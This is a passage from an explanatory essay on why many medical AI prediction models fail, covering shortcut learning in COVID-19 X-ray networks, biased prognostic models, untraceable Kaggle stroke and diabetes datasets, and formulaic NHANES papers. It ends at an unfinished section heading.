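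To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
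| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the division became more uneven, the network did better on familiar hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is clear. All five groups had the same number of patients and the same overall rate of pneumonia, so collecting more patients in the same uneven way would not have solved the problem.

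In many COVID-19 datasets, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset of this kind from 408 COVID-19 X-rays in Cohen and colleagues' collection and 112,120 NIH X-rays of people without the disease. They trained a standard network on it, following the approach of several published models, including Hemdan and colleagues'. When they tested the network on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance.

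DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the fall. Simpler networks did no better at the new hospitals, so the network's complexity did not explain it. The Spanish patients might have had milder disease that does not show on an X-ray, but the gap remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

They then examined which parts of the image affected the network's answer. Maps of the most influential areas often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. To test the markers' effect, they swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimate of the odds that the negative image showed COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This was a single pair of images, so the size of the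 effect may not be typical. The network did respond to some signs of the disease. When the researchers trained a program to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, it changed the markers but also made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does.

Taking all the images from one region did not prevent the problem. A network that DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Valencia images also did well on new images from the same source and badly on images from elsewhere. The positive and negative images came from different sets of hospitals and different years, which probably left enough differences for the network to use.

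External validation will not catch every shortcut either, because some work everywhere. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air, and a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two large public datasets when images with drains were excluded. Since hospitals everywhere use drains, such a model could pass a test at a new hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

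### Errors in the labels

The NIH images that supplied so many negative examples also have unreliable labels. Software assigned the labels from radiologists' written reports. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner later reviewed samples of the images and found many labels that did not match them.

The definition of pneumonia also varied between hospitals. Zech and colleagues' software marked a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, a looser standard than at the NIH or in Indiana. This probably explains part of the large difference in pneumonia rates, as does the fact that many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray. These labelling errors matter little for a model that only separates COVID-19 from everything else, because the NIH took its X-rays between 1992 and 2015, before COVID-19 existed. They matter more for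 a model that has to tell COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia, which is the distinction doctors needed.

### Models that predicted how ill patients would become

Most COVID-19 prediction models estimated a patient's prognosis, usually from data such as age and blood test results. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a review begun in the first months of the pandemic and updated until 2022. The final version covers 731 models or validations of models, 606 of them prognostic. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high for 545 of the 606, unclear for 32 and low for 29.

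The most common fault was a small sample, which affected 67% of the 606. The median team developed its model on 414 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome the model was meant to predict, such as death or admission to intensive care. With so few events, overfitting is likely. But many of the faults had nothing to do with sample size. In 56% of cases the researchers evaluated performance incompletely or with unsuitable statistics, and in 48% they mishandled missing data. They did not publish the equation for 69% of the new models.

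Only seven of the 381 newly developed models had a low risk of bias. Four, called Qcovid, estimated the risk of hospital admission or death for people in the general population, and drew on the records of about six million patients of British family doctors. The other three were for patients in hospital or arriving at an emergency department. The model with the smallest development sample was built on 1,276 patients, of whom 389 died or went into intensive care, and was then tested on 6,237 more, some in other countries. All seven models had external validation and used information that doctors routinely collect. Two of the seven extended NEWS2, a score that predates the pandemic and combines signs such as heart rate and oxygen level.

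The three trustworthy models for patients had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.80, below the median of 0.81 for all models that predicted outcomes in COVID-19 patients. As with the Alzheimer's studies, a hospital choosing by reported score would have passed them over.

Large samples did not guarantee good models. The 13 models for the general population had a median development sample of more than 1.6 million people, but eight predicted a substitute outcome, such as hospital admission for other kinds of pneumonia. Even a million records of this kind may be less useful than a few thousand that record the intended outcome.

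The remaining 22 low-risk results all came from one study that validated existing models. *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) tested the models on 411 patients at a single British centre. The AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. For predicting death in hospital, the best new model scored 0.76, the same as the Rapid Emergency Medicine Score, a general score from before the pandemic.

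### Eight models tested in 18 countries

De Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, carried out a much larger test. They obtained the records of 46,914 hospital patients in 18 countries and used them to test eight models that predicted death. They had already excluded models based on images and those developed on unrepresentative patients, so these were among the more promising. The four that ranked patients best were:

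| Model | AUC in the original development data | AUC in the original validation | Average AUC across the new data | Deaths for every 100 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 71 |
| Wang clinical model | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 65 |
| Xie model | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 96 |
| Hu model | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 61 |

The 4C Mortality Score had the lowest AUC in its original paper and the highest in the new data. Its original confidence interval was narrow, from 0.78 to 0.79, which implies a large sample, while the Wang model's ran from 0.80 to 0.95. Wynants and colleagues did not list the 4C score among their low-risk models, so a high risk of bias is a reason to distrust a model's reported performance but does not prove that the model is poor.

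The models were worse at calibration than at ranking patients by risk. On average the 4C score predicted too many deaths, and the error varied so much between places that a new hospital could expect anything from 21 to 239 deaths for every 100 predicted. The Xie model overestimated risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk patients, and it looks well calibrated in the table only because these errors cancel out. De Jong and colleagues concluded that all the models need adjusting to local data before anyone uses them in a new country or hospital.

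Even an adjusted model could soon go out of date. Most of the data came from before widespread vaccination, and treatment improved during the pandemic, so a model that estimated the risk of death correctly in 2020 would probably overestimate it later. Missing data was another obstacle. The researchers could test the 4C score in only six of their 27 groups of patients, because the other groups' records lacked some of the information it requires. A hospital with the same gaps in its records cannot use the score, however accurate it is.

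### Scarce data or avoidable mistakes

One explanation is that the data were inadequate. Nobody could have trained a reliable network on the 123 X-rays that Cohen and colleagues had in March 2020. Roberts and colleagues concluded that the public datasets were too small and not good enough, and every study in their review that used public data had a high or unclear risk of bias. No analysis can fully separate signs of the disease from differences between sources when all the positive images come from one place and all the negative ones from another.

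Yet teams could have avoided many of the flaws with the data they had. The NIH collection was public and its patients' average age was 47, so nobody had to use small children as controls. Using the NIH images instead would have removed the age difference, though not the other differences between sources that DeGrave and colleagues found. Teams also needed no extra patients to describe how they resized the images, report a confidence interval or draw modest conclusions. *The Performance of Deep Neural Networks in Differentiating Chest X-Rays*, a paper from August 2020, calls its network "a robust and useful tool" based on 50 COVID-19 images, although it also lists the small sample as a limitation.

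Wynants and colleagues found that a quarter of the prognostic models and validations (151) had a low risk of bias in everything except the analysis, and they believe better statistics could have prevented those problems. This may overestimate how much was avoidable, since their rating of the analysis also covers sample size, which no statistical method can increase.

Samples were small partly because of how researchers chose to work. *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Severe COVID-19*, a 2022 review, found 71 studies that had each produced a rule for predicting death from COVID-19, 40 of them using patients from China. Some hospitals supplied patients to several of the studies that Wynants and colleagues reviewed. Pooling these patients would have produced fewer models, each based on more events, although privacy rules and the lack of common record formats made pooling slow. A team with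 only its own patients could instead test existing models. Gupta and colleagues tested 22 on 411 patients, almost exactly the median number that other teams used to develop a new model, though their 115 deaths gave them more events than most. Still, a hospital with a few hundred patients could often have contributed more by testing existing models than by adding another, which supports the view that publishing rewards were part of the problem.

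Image collections eventually grew, and by June 2022 *COVIDx CXR-3* (2022) offered 30,386 X-rays from 17,026 patients in at least 51 countries. Later X-ray models still had mixed results, which suggests that scarcity was not the only obstacle. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.925 on the team's own data and 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 9,860 patients from a single institution, which avoids the worst differences between sources. The network's AUC was 0.76, and it fell to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. These results suggest that an X-ray may not contain enough information to identify COVID-19 reliably, in which case neither more data nor stricter journals would have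 produced the tool that researchers hoped for.

Papers still report near-perfect scores. *COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images*, published in September 2025, uses data from 87,231 patients in 19 countries and reports that its model detected more than 98% of cases in cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the same dataset into training and test portions. Like any internal test, cross-validation cannot rule out that the model relied on shortcuts.

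### Whether an emergency is a fair test

A pandemic strengthens both causes, because data on a new disease are scarcest at the start, when the rewards for publishing quickly are greatest. James Rudd, a senior researcher on the Roberts review, says in the University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2* that "some publications were no doubt rushed". Most of the papers his team examined had not been peer reviewed. The share of bad models in 2020 is therefore a poor guide to the share in an ordinary year.

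Haste does not fully explain the models' weaknesses. From July 2020, Wynants and colleagues added only peer-reviewed articles to their review, and their last update contributed 499 of the 731 models and validations. Most of the work they examined had therefore passed peer review, yet they rated 90% of the prognostic results at high risk of bias. Haris and colleagues gave the same rating to 66% of the stroke models in their review, which were not produced in an emergency. The difference may come partly from the pandemic and partly from the diseases or the reviewers. Zech and colleagues had also published their warning about shortcuts more than a year before the first COVID-19 model.

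The pandemic is a weaker test of whether hospitals would have used a good diagnostic model. PCR tests became widely available after the summer of 2020, and Wynants and colleagues later dropped diagnostic models from their review because testing had made them less relevant. A team that spent a year collecting representative X-rays and validating its model at several hospitals would have finished after most of the need had passed.

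## Stroke and diabetes models trained on untraceable Kaggle data

Many published models for stroke and diabetes use tables from Kaggle that nobody can trace to real patients, even though large, carefully collected datasets exist, such as the China Kadoorie Biobank. Researchers have studied both diseases for decades and, unlike with COVID-19, did not have to build models in a hurry.

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), was looking for research data when he noticed that popular Kaggle datasets came with no information about their origin. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two of them, one on stroke and one on diabetes. They looked for data provenance, the record of who collected the data, from whom, when, where, how and why. Nine items in TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for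 prediction models, ask for such details, and the datasets met none of them, according to QUT (2026). The team found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built prediction models from one dataset or the other, with first authors from 32 countries.

Without provenance, nobody can tell which patients a model suits. If the stroke table came from a specialist clinic, strokes would be far more common in it than among a family doctor's patients, and a model trained on it would overestimate those patients' risk. It may also be unclear what the model predicts. *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction*, a paper from April 2026, uses the Kaggle stroke table and describes the label as whether the patient has had a stroke. The table has no dates, so staff might have recorded a patient's weight and glucose after the stroke. Chun and colleagues avoided this problem by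 excluding everyone who had already had a stroke. A model trained on the Kaggle table may only identify past strokes, which the patients' doctors already know about.

Convenient tables have limited research on kidney disease in the same way. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review from October 2026, covers 169 studies. Sixty of them used one public table of 400 cases, and ten used other public benchmarks. All 70 built models to detect or classify existing kidney disease rather than predict who would develop it. The studies that predicted future disease used sources such as registries and long-term patient cohorts, which record the order of events.

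### Signs that the patients may not be real

Gibson and his colleagues also found thousands of duplicated patients in the records, Retraction Watch reports. Some duplicates are expected when a table has few columns and rounded values, because two real people can have identical rows, but thousands need an explanation. Duplicates also cause leakage whenever a random split puts copies in both the training and test sets.

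The tables also had almost no missing values. In Code & Cure's *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*, a podcast episode about the study, an emergency physician says that no real dataset of 50,000 people would have everyone's height and weight. Someone could have deleted the incomplete records without mentioning it, but that would change who is in the table, for example by removing the patients of a poor clinic that had no scales.

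A reader with some medical knowledge could also notice that the diabetes table shows no strong association between blood glucose and HbA1c, a test that reflects average glucose over about three months. A single glucose reading rises after a meal, so the two will not match exactly, but people with high values on one should usually have high values on the other. A program that made up each column separately could give every column a realistic range but would lose this relationship.

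These signs do not prove that anyone invented the data. The preprint described both datasets as "likely to be simulated or fabricated" (quoted in Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup*, 2026). The abstract of the published version says only that their authenticity could not be verified. This weaker claim is enough to rule out medical use, because a model's developers must show that the patients in their data are real.

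A model can score well even if its patients are invented. If someone generates the data from a simple rule, such as stroke risk doubling with every ten years of age, a model can learn that rule from the training rows and do just as well on the test rows, because the same rule produced both. Its AUC then depends on how much random variation the data's creator added, and only a test on real patients would reveal the problem.

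### From a free download to a clinic

Google owns Kaggle, which hosts more than 550,000 datasets and lets any user add more. The podcast's hosts say the two tables have been downloaded about 290,000 times. Most of the people who downloaded them were probably learning to program, and at least one of the tables came with a notice restricting it to educational use. A copy on another platform, *Stroke Prediction Dataset*, lists its source as confidential and allows only educational use, but also includes a request that anyone using the data in research credit the author.

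Training a model on such a table takes little time, and it is easy to make a mistake that improves the score. Strokes are rare, so a model can be right about most people by predicting that nobody will have one. To prevent this, researchers often oversample, adding artificial stroke cases by copying or blending real ones. They should set the test patients aside first, because otherwise the test set will contain copies or blends of patients the model has already seen. *Predicting stroke occurrence* (2025), a student project, found this error in more than nine published papers that used an open stroke dataset. When the student set the test patients aside before oversampling, performance fell.

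According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Most of the 125 studies had no ethics statement, which papers on patient data normally include.

Several authors stated where the stroke data came from, but they disagreed. Two papers mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, while others mentioned clinical volunteers, electronic health records from the consultancy McKinsey & Company, or "prestigious healthcare organizations" including the World Health Organization. Adrian Barnett, who supervises Gibson, says most of these authors were "clearly lying", but some may have copied a claim from an earlier paper without checking it. One paper said the source was unknown but still made clinical recommendations.

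Gibson and his colleagues found citations to the models in 86 review articles. Barnett describes "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the original studies. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review from 2024, shows how this can happen. Ten of the articles it covers used Kaggle data, three used electronic health records and two used disease registries. Its largest dataset has 512,726 records, exactly the number of people in the China Kadoorie Biobank, so the review apparently compares data from years of follow-up with data downloaded free from Kaggle. The algorithm with the highest score in such a comparison may just have used the easiest data. Some of the 86 reviews, however, may have criticised the models they cited.

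The Medical Republic reports that authors turned 11 of the models into computer or phone tools. Two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when it published its article. Three models had evidence of use in clinical practice. Retraction Watch describes one paper that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that claimed its model had diagnosed a stroke, and a third whose authors said they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. This evidence comes from the authors, and it does not show how many patients were involved or whether any were harmed. A medical device patent registered to two Californian universities cites another of the models, but that does not mean the device uses it. No policy document cited any of the 125 studies.

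Even so, a few models based on untraceable data seem to have come close to being used on patients, while many better models have not. One reason may be that nobody had to test these few before they got that far. Graham Walker, who founded the clinical calculator company MDCalc, wrote of the modellers, reviewers and others involved: "Each layer assumed the previous one had done the work."

### Photographs of celebrities and children

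Some Kaggle image collections are even less suitable. One, in a folder named "droopy", supposedly contains photographs of 1,024 different stroke patients. Barnett and Gibson found Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig among them, several more than once. A December 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* used this collection and another to train a model meant to detect strokes in real time. Gibson found the paper by searching Google Scholar for "Kaggle" and "stroke".

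Many of the other photographs showed Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by a stroke. Doctors need to tell the two apart quickly, because only a stroke needs emergency treatment to save brain tissue. A model trained on Bell's palsy photographs labelled as strokes would learn to confuse them. Smut Clyde reports in *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*, a scathing blog post about research fraud, that the uploader had gathered the pictures from Google Images to experiment with generating images, and that many came from a plastic surgeon's before-and-after pages.

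Many more papers used another Kaggle collection. In 2019 a retired engineer took 2,940 photographs of children from the internet, labelled half of the children autistic and uploaded the photographs. Nobody had confirmed the diagnoses or obtained the families' consent. The news site *The Transmitter* found more than 90 papers and preprints that used some version of the collection, and reported in December 2025 that the publisher Springer Nature had taken action on nearly 40 publications.

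Smut Clyde writes that after Kaggle removed the collection, the engineer posted it on Google Drive and other people uploaded their own copies, one of which had grown to 3,374 images. An author who downloads one of these copies may never see the complaints about the original.

### What copies of medical datasets lose

Even a well-documented dataset can become untraceable after enough copying. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) examines how Kaggle and a similar site, HuggingFace, share and document 30 heavily cited datasets, ten of them medical. The original release of a medical dataset typically includes details such as each patient's age and sex, but copies often keep only the images and diagnoses, because programmers need nothing else to train a network. The researchers also found duplicate images, missing documentation and vague licences.

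These losses make it easier to repeat the errors seen in the Alzheimer's and COVID-19 models. Without patient IDs, researchers cannot keep each person's scans together when they split the data. Without the name of the hospital or scanner, they cannot check for shortcuts, and without ages they may not notice that the patients are small children.

HuggingFace gives uploaders a standard form for describing their data but does not require them to use it. Among the other platforms that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues discuss, only PhysioNet, which distributes the MIMIC-IV hospital records, consistently collects detailed documentation. They note that machine-learning researchers get little credit for documenting data. In these cases the original data may have been good, but easy copying and uploading made them worse.

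Copies of a dataset can also gain labels that the original never had. *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes more than a dozen papers since 2023 that claimed to predict a person's blood type from a fingerprint, and the papers report high accuracy. They used several Kaggle collections, but the images all appear to come from one original dataset, which does not record blood types. If someone had assigned the blood types at random, no model could have predicted them for new people. The reported accuracy would then need another explanation, such as pictures of the same finger in both the training and test sets, or labels that followed some other feature of the images.

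Uploaders also combine tables. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* (Elzeki, April 2026) merges three Kaggle tables on stroke, heart disease and cardiovascular conditions into one, described as containing 143,960 patient records. It is on Mendeley Data, a repository for research data. A team that finds it there has to trace three earlier uploads to learn whether any of the patients are real. The merged table is also much larger than any of the three, so a model trained on it could easily satisfy a reviewer who checks only the sample size.

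### How authors, Kaggle and publishers responded

Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. One author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the dataset, and argued that this made it "a commonly accepted resource". Bad data can become respectable this way, because each published paper makes the next author and peer reviewer less likely to ask where the data came from. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April 2026 because the authors could not provide information about the data's provenance or accuracy.

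After *PLOS One* retracted another team's paper on autistic children's faces, the team similarly said it had used the Kaggle data in good faith and followed what it considered standard practice in AI and computer science. This may well be true. Computer scientists often compare algorithms on shared benchmarks, where it may matter little whether the rows describe real people, but it matters a great deal once a paper recommends the algorithm to doctors.

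Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on its users to describe where data come from. It said synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real data, are "entirely legitimate" for developing and benchmarking models, but not as the main evidence for medical research or decisions. It also said the stroke and diabetes tables did not break its terms of service. Synthetic data can be useful, for example, for checking that a program runs before giving it access to confidential records. But users can only follow Kaggle's advice if they know which datasets are synthetic. A Kaggle representative told Gibson that the company was working on ways to highlight them. Gibson and his colleagues want both tables removed.

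Publishers have moved slowly. Of the 11 papers Springer Nature published, it had retracted three and was investigating another three when Retraction Watch reported on the study. Elsevier had published nine and MDPI 11, and both said they were investigating. By 10 July 2026, QUT had counted seven retractions among the 125 studies. Barnett and Gibson have asked journals to attach a warning to all the papers. A June retraction notice, which Smut Clyde reproduces, gives as its reason that provenance and validity "cannot be confirmed". Journals can therefore act without proving that anyone fabricated the data, which would take much longer.

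### Whether real data were out of reach

The data explanation fits part of this case, because real stroke records exist but are hard to get. *Risk prediction of 30-day mortality after stroke using machine learning* used the United Kingdom's national stroke registry, which other researchers can access only on request and with official permission. MIMIC-IV is free to approved users, but it holds one hospital's records, which cannot replace a study that follows healthy people to see who has a stroke. *Deep learning in acute ischemic stroke imaging*, a review from June 2026, calls the use of private hospital data the greatest obstacle to reproducing studies in its field and lists Kaggle collections among the alternatives. For a researcher whose country has no registry, a Kaggle table may be the only stroke data available this year.

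Scarcity can explain why researchers downloaded the tables, but not why so many recommended the results for patients or stated origins that they could not have known. They could have said that they did not know where the data came from. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, a paper from October 2026, uses 1,000 records as a benchmark for methods and states that its authors cannot tell whether the measurements came from real patients. Such a paper can show that a technique runs, but it offers little evidence about which technique would work best on patients.

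Basic checks would have exposed the problems. Anyone who can train a neural network can count duplicate rows and empty cells with a few lines of code. Looking for a source on the Kaggle page takes a minute, and recognising Sylvester Stallone requires no medical training. Only the weak link between glucose and HbA1c took expertise to notice. The authors could have made these checks first, then the peer reviewers and editors, and then the people who wrote the 86 reviews.

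The problem with some papers was what they claimed about their data, not the data themselves. *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* (Wolsink, 2026) describes three papers that claimed to detect deception from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, but cited an open dataset of Wolsink's that contains no EEG recordings. A retraction decision came three days after the first public comment. Smut Clyde describes a paper on autism that reported EEG data from 80 participants, although its stated source had recorded two people. The journal retracted it in May 2026. Better access to hospital records would not have prevented papers like these.

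Smut Clyde suspects that many such papers come from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce articles and sell authorship of them, and that in some cases nobody ran the analysis. The blog's evidence includes irrelevant citations shared between unrelated papers and descriptions that do not match the datasets. This evidence is suggestive but does not show how many of the 125 studies came from paper mills. Gibson's explanation is simpler. He told The Medical Republic that collecting data takes a lot of time and money, and that using an existing dataset "speeds up the research process dramatically".

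The case therefore gives more support to the explanation that weak models are easy to produce and publish than to the one that blames poor data, but the weakest barrier was the check before publication. Researchers could have written many of the same papers using logistic regression on a spreadsheet, without modern AI tools. It is less clear how many medical models use untraceable data, because Gibson and his colleagues chose two popular tables that already looked suspicious, and their 125 studies are therefore not a representative sample. The team is now doing a follow-up study to estimate the share.

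Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician at KU Leuven who also worked on the review of COVID-19 models, thinks repositories cannot control how people use their data but should document the data better. Gibson and his colleagues want journals to require a statement of where the data came from. But an author could make up a source, such as a clinic in Bangladesh, so editors would also need to ask for evidence. *Scientific Reports* asked for information about the data behind the papers it retracted, but only after publishing them.

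## Formulaic papers from NHANES, a well-documented public dataset

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a US government survey whose data anyone can download for free. According to the Yale School of Public Health's guide *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey*, the government started it in 1959, and its results have changed medical treatment and public policy. Every year staff visit selected areas of the country, interview people about their health and diet, examine them at a nearby medical centre and run laboratory tests. Each two-year survey aims to recruit about 10,000 new participants, and the latest covers more than 700 variables.

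Unlike the Kaggle stroke and diabetes tables, NHANES has a thorough record of where its data come from. The National Center for Health Statistics, which runs the survey, publishes the exact wording of the questions, the laboratory methods and the consent documents, according to its guidance for authors and editors (NCHS, 2026). If untraceable or badly collected data were the main cause of weak medical papers, we would expect few of those papers to use NHANES.

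### A formula for writing papers

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers that link a single predictor to a health condition. They found 341, in 147 journals. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The search relied on words in titles, such as "association" and "cross-sectional", so part of the rise could be due to titles becoming more descriptive. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found that the number of NHANES papers of all kinds only doubled between 2022 and 2024, which is too little growth to explain the rise.

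Most of these papers report associations and do not train a prediction model. A typical one might report that people with low blood levels of vitamin D are more likely to be depressed, which does not give a doctor a risk estimate for any patient. The papers are still useful evidence about the low-barrier explanation, because they show what researchers produce when the data are good, the analysis is easy and publishing brings rewards.

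To write a formulaic NHANES paper, a researcher picks a predictor and a condition, extracts the data with a ready-made software package and runs a regression, usually adjusting for factors such as age, sex, smoking and education. The result is typically an odds ratio, which compares the odds of having the condition in people with different values of the predictor. The next paper needs only a different predictor or condition. The 341 papers covered 169 predictors and 138 conditions, which make more than 23,000 possible pairs. Researchers can also reverse a pair. One study used C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, to predict gum disease, and another used gum disease to predict C-reactive protein.

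Considering one predictor at a time can be misleading. People who cannot afford good food may be short of vitamin D and also depressed, without the first causing the second. Maupin and colleagues cite an NHANES analysis in which the link between vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjustment for food security and diet quality. They found that three papers reporting the simple link had received 15 times as many citations as this more careful analysis. The low-barrier explanation requires that weak work obscure sound work, and this is a direct example, though it is only one and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

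### Why some findings are probably chance

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there is no true association. Suppose a team tests 100 predictors that have nothing to do with depression. About five will pass the threshold anyway, and if the tests are independent, the probability that at least one will pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. If the team publishes those five results in separate papers and never mentions the other 95, each paper will look sound. With 700 unrelated variables, about 35 would pass.

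Statisticians deal with this by making the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest method divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a team running 100 tests would require a p-value below 0.0005. Suchak and colleagues used a less severe method, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results it accepts. It ranks the m results from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives the result at rank k a limit of

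0.05k / [m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)].

It then finds the lowest-ranked result that is within its limit, and accepts that result and all those above it.

Suchak and colleagues applied this correction to 28 papers on depression, the most popular condition, each of which reported a significant association. With 28 results, the limit is about 0.00045 times the rank. The result at rank 13 had a p-value of 0.002, below its limit of 0.0059. The next two were tied at 0.008, above the higher of their limits, 0.0068. The other 13 also exceeded their limits, with p-values between 0.020 and 0.044, not far below the usual threshold. Only 13 of the 28 associations therefore remained significant.

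An association that fails the correction is not necessarily false, and researchers can reasonably disagree about how many tests to count. Counting 28 may well be too lenient, because it covers only published findings and nobody knows how many other predictors researchers tried. The problem can also arise without dishonesty. Reviewers would expect a correction from one team that tested all 28 predictors, but 28 honest teams that each test one and publish separately will see no need for it. The literature will then contain just as many false findings as if one team had tested all 28 without correcting.

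### Papers that used only some of the years

A researcher can also get more chances at a significant result by choosing which years to analyse. The ten two-year surveys from 1999 to 2018 can form 55 unbroken periods. A result that narrowly misses the significance threshold in one period may meet it in another, although the periods overlap and so are not 55 independent chances.

Suchak and colleagues checked which years of NHANES data were used in 14 papers on an index of inflammation calculated from blood cell counts. Only four used all the years available when they were published. Two of the 14 examined the link between the index and diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed for 1999 to 2020. Using a subset can be legitimate, for instance if a laboratory changed its methods, but the authors should explain why they did it. Otherwise,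 a reader cannot tell whether they chose the years before or after seeing the results.

### What AI tools and paper mills contributed

The timing suggests that AI tools contributed to the rise but did not start it. Suchak and colleagues' figures imply 11 papers in 2021, and the number tripled in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. Software packages that extract NHANES data automatically are older than ChatGPT. But the largest increases came in 2023 and 2024, when researchers could also use chatbots to write code and text.

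Maupin and colleagues looked for redundant papers, which analyse the same predictor and condition in the same national population with only minor differences. They found 411, with numbers rising from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024. Six papers in a single year linked kidney disease to the oxidative balance score, a measure based on diet and lifestyle. Some authors may not have known about the other papers, and the first paper on each topic was not redundant when it appeared.

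The researchers then tested how easily AI could produce such papers. They had language models reword three published articles, altered the numbers to suit a slightly different group of participants, and corrected the errors. This took about two hours per paper. A leading plagiarism checker found no single-source match above 5%, the usual threshold for concern. The test did not include editors or peer reviewers, who might have noticed other problems. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably need less correction.

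This technique is useful to paper mills, which sell papers to students, scientists and doctors who need publications to advance their careers (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, *Fake publications in biomedical science*, 2025). Real data from a respected survey suit a paper mill better than invented data, because a reviewer who repeats the analysis will get the same numbers. Real data also give a paper instant credibility, as the Frontiers editor Arch Mainous argues in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (2025).

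None of this shows which papers came from paper mills, and Suchak and colleagues make no accusations about individual papers. They note that lead authors with a Chinese affiliation wrote 2 of the 25 papers published before 2021 and 292 of the 316 published since. They suggest this may reflect different incentives in China, or a few small groups each producing many papers. Simone Ragavooloo, who works on research integrity at Frontiers, thinks the trend probably also includes "well-meaning authors" in a system that values output.

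### Models trained on public health surveys

Researchers also train prediction models on NHANES, but there is less evidence about how good these models are. Some follow a similar formula. *A machine learning model for predicting obesity risk in patients with diabetes* (2025) compares nine standard algorithms on data from 2007 to 2018. NHANES examines each participant once, so a model trained on these data alone can identify people who are already obese but not those who will become obese. A doctor can already identify obesity by measuring a patient's height and weight. Another team could produce a new paper by running the same software on a different condition.

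The obesity paper used survey weights to describe the participants but not to build the model. NHANES deliberately over-recruits from some groups, and weights correct for this. If a group is twice as common in the survey as in the country, each of its members should count half as much. A model built without weights may still rank people well but be poorly calibrated for the US population. NCHS generally advises against unweighted analyses. It also warns that people from the same sampled area tend to be alike, so an analysis that ignores the sampling design will make results look more precise than they are.

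Other papers are open about these limits. *Machine Learning-Based predictive model for adolescent metabolic syndrome* (2025) acknowledges that data collected at one point in time cannot show how the condition develops, and that the model needs validation on local patients. *Leakage-Controlled and Survey-Weighted Machine Learning for Neonatal Mortality Risk Prediction* (2026) uses India's national health survey to predict which newborns will die. The researchers tried to prevent leakage, but households from the same sampled area could still appear in both the training and test sets. They also had no independent dataset for external validation, and better statistics alone could not have made up for that.

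Good public data can also support sound work on prediction. *External validation reveals setting-dependent performance of TyG-related indices for HbA1c-defined prediabetes* (2026) used seven NHANES surveys to study how well some simple blood measures identify people at risk of diabetes. It kept the survey weights and sampling design, then tested the measures on independent data and found that performance depended on the setting. These examples show that NHANES supports both formulaic and careful models, but they don't show how common each kind is.

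### What publishers did

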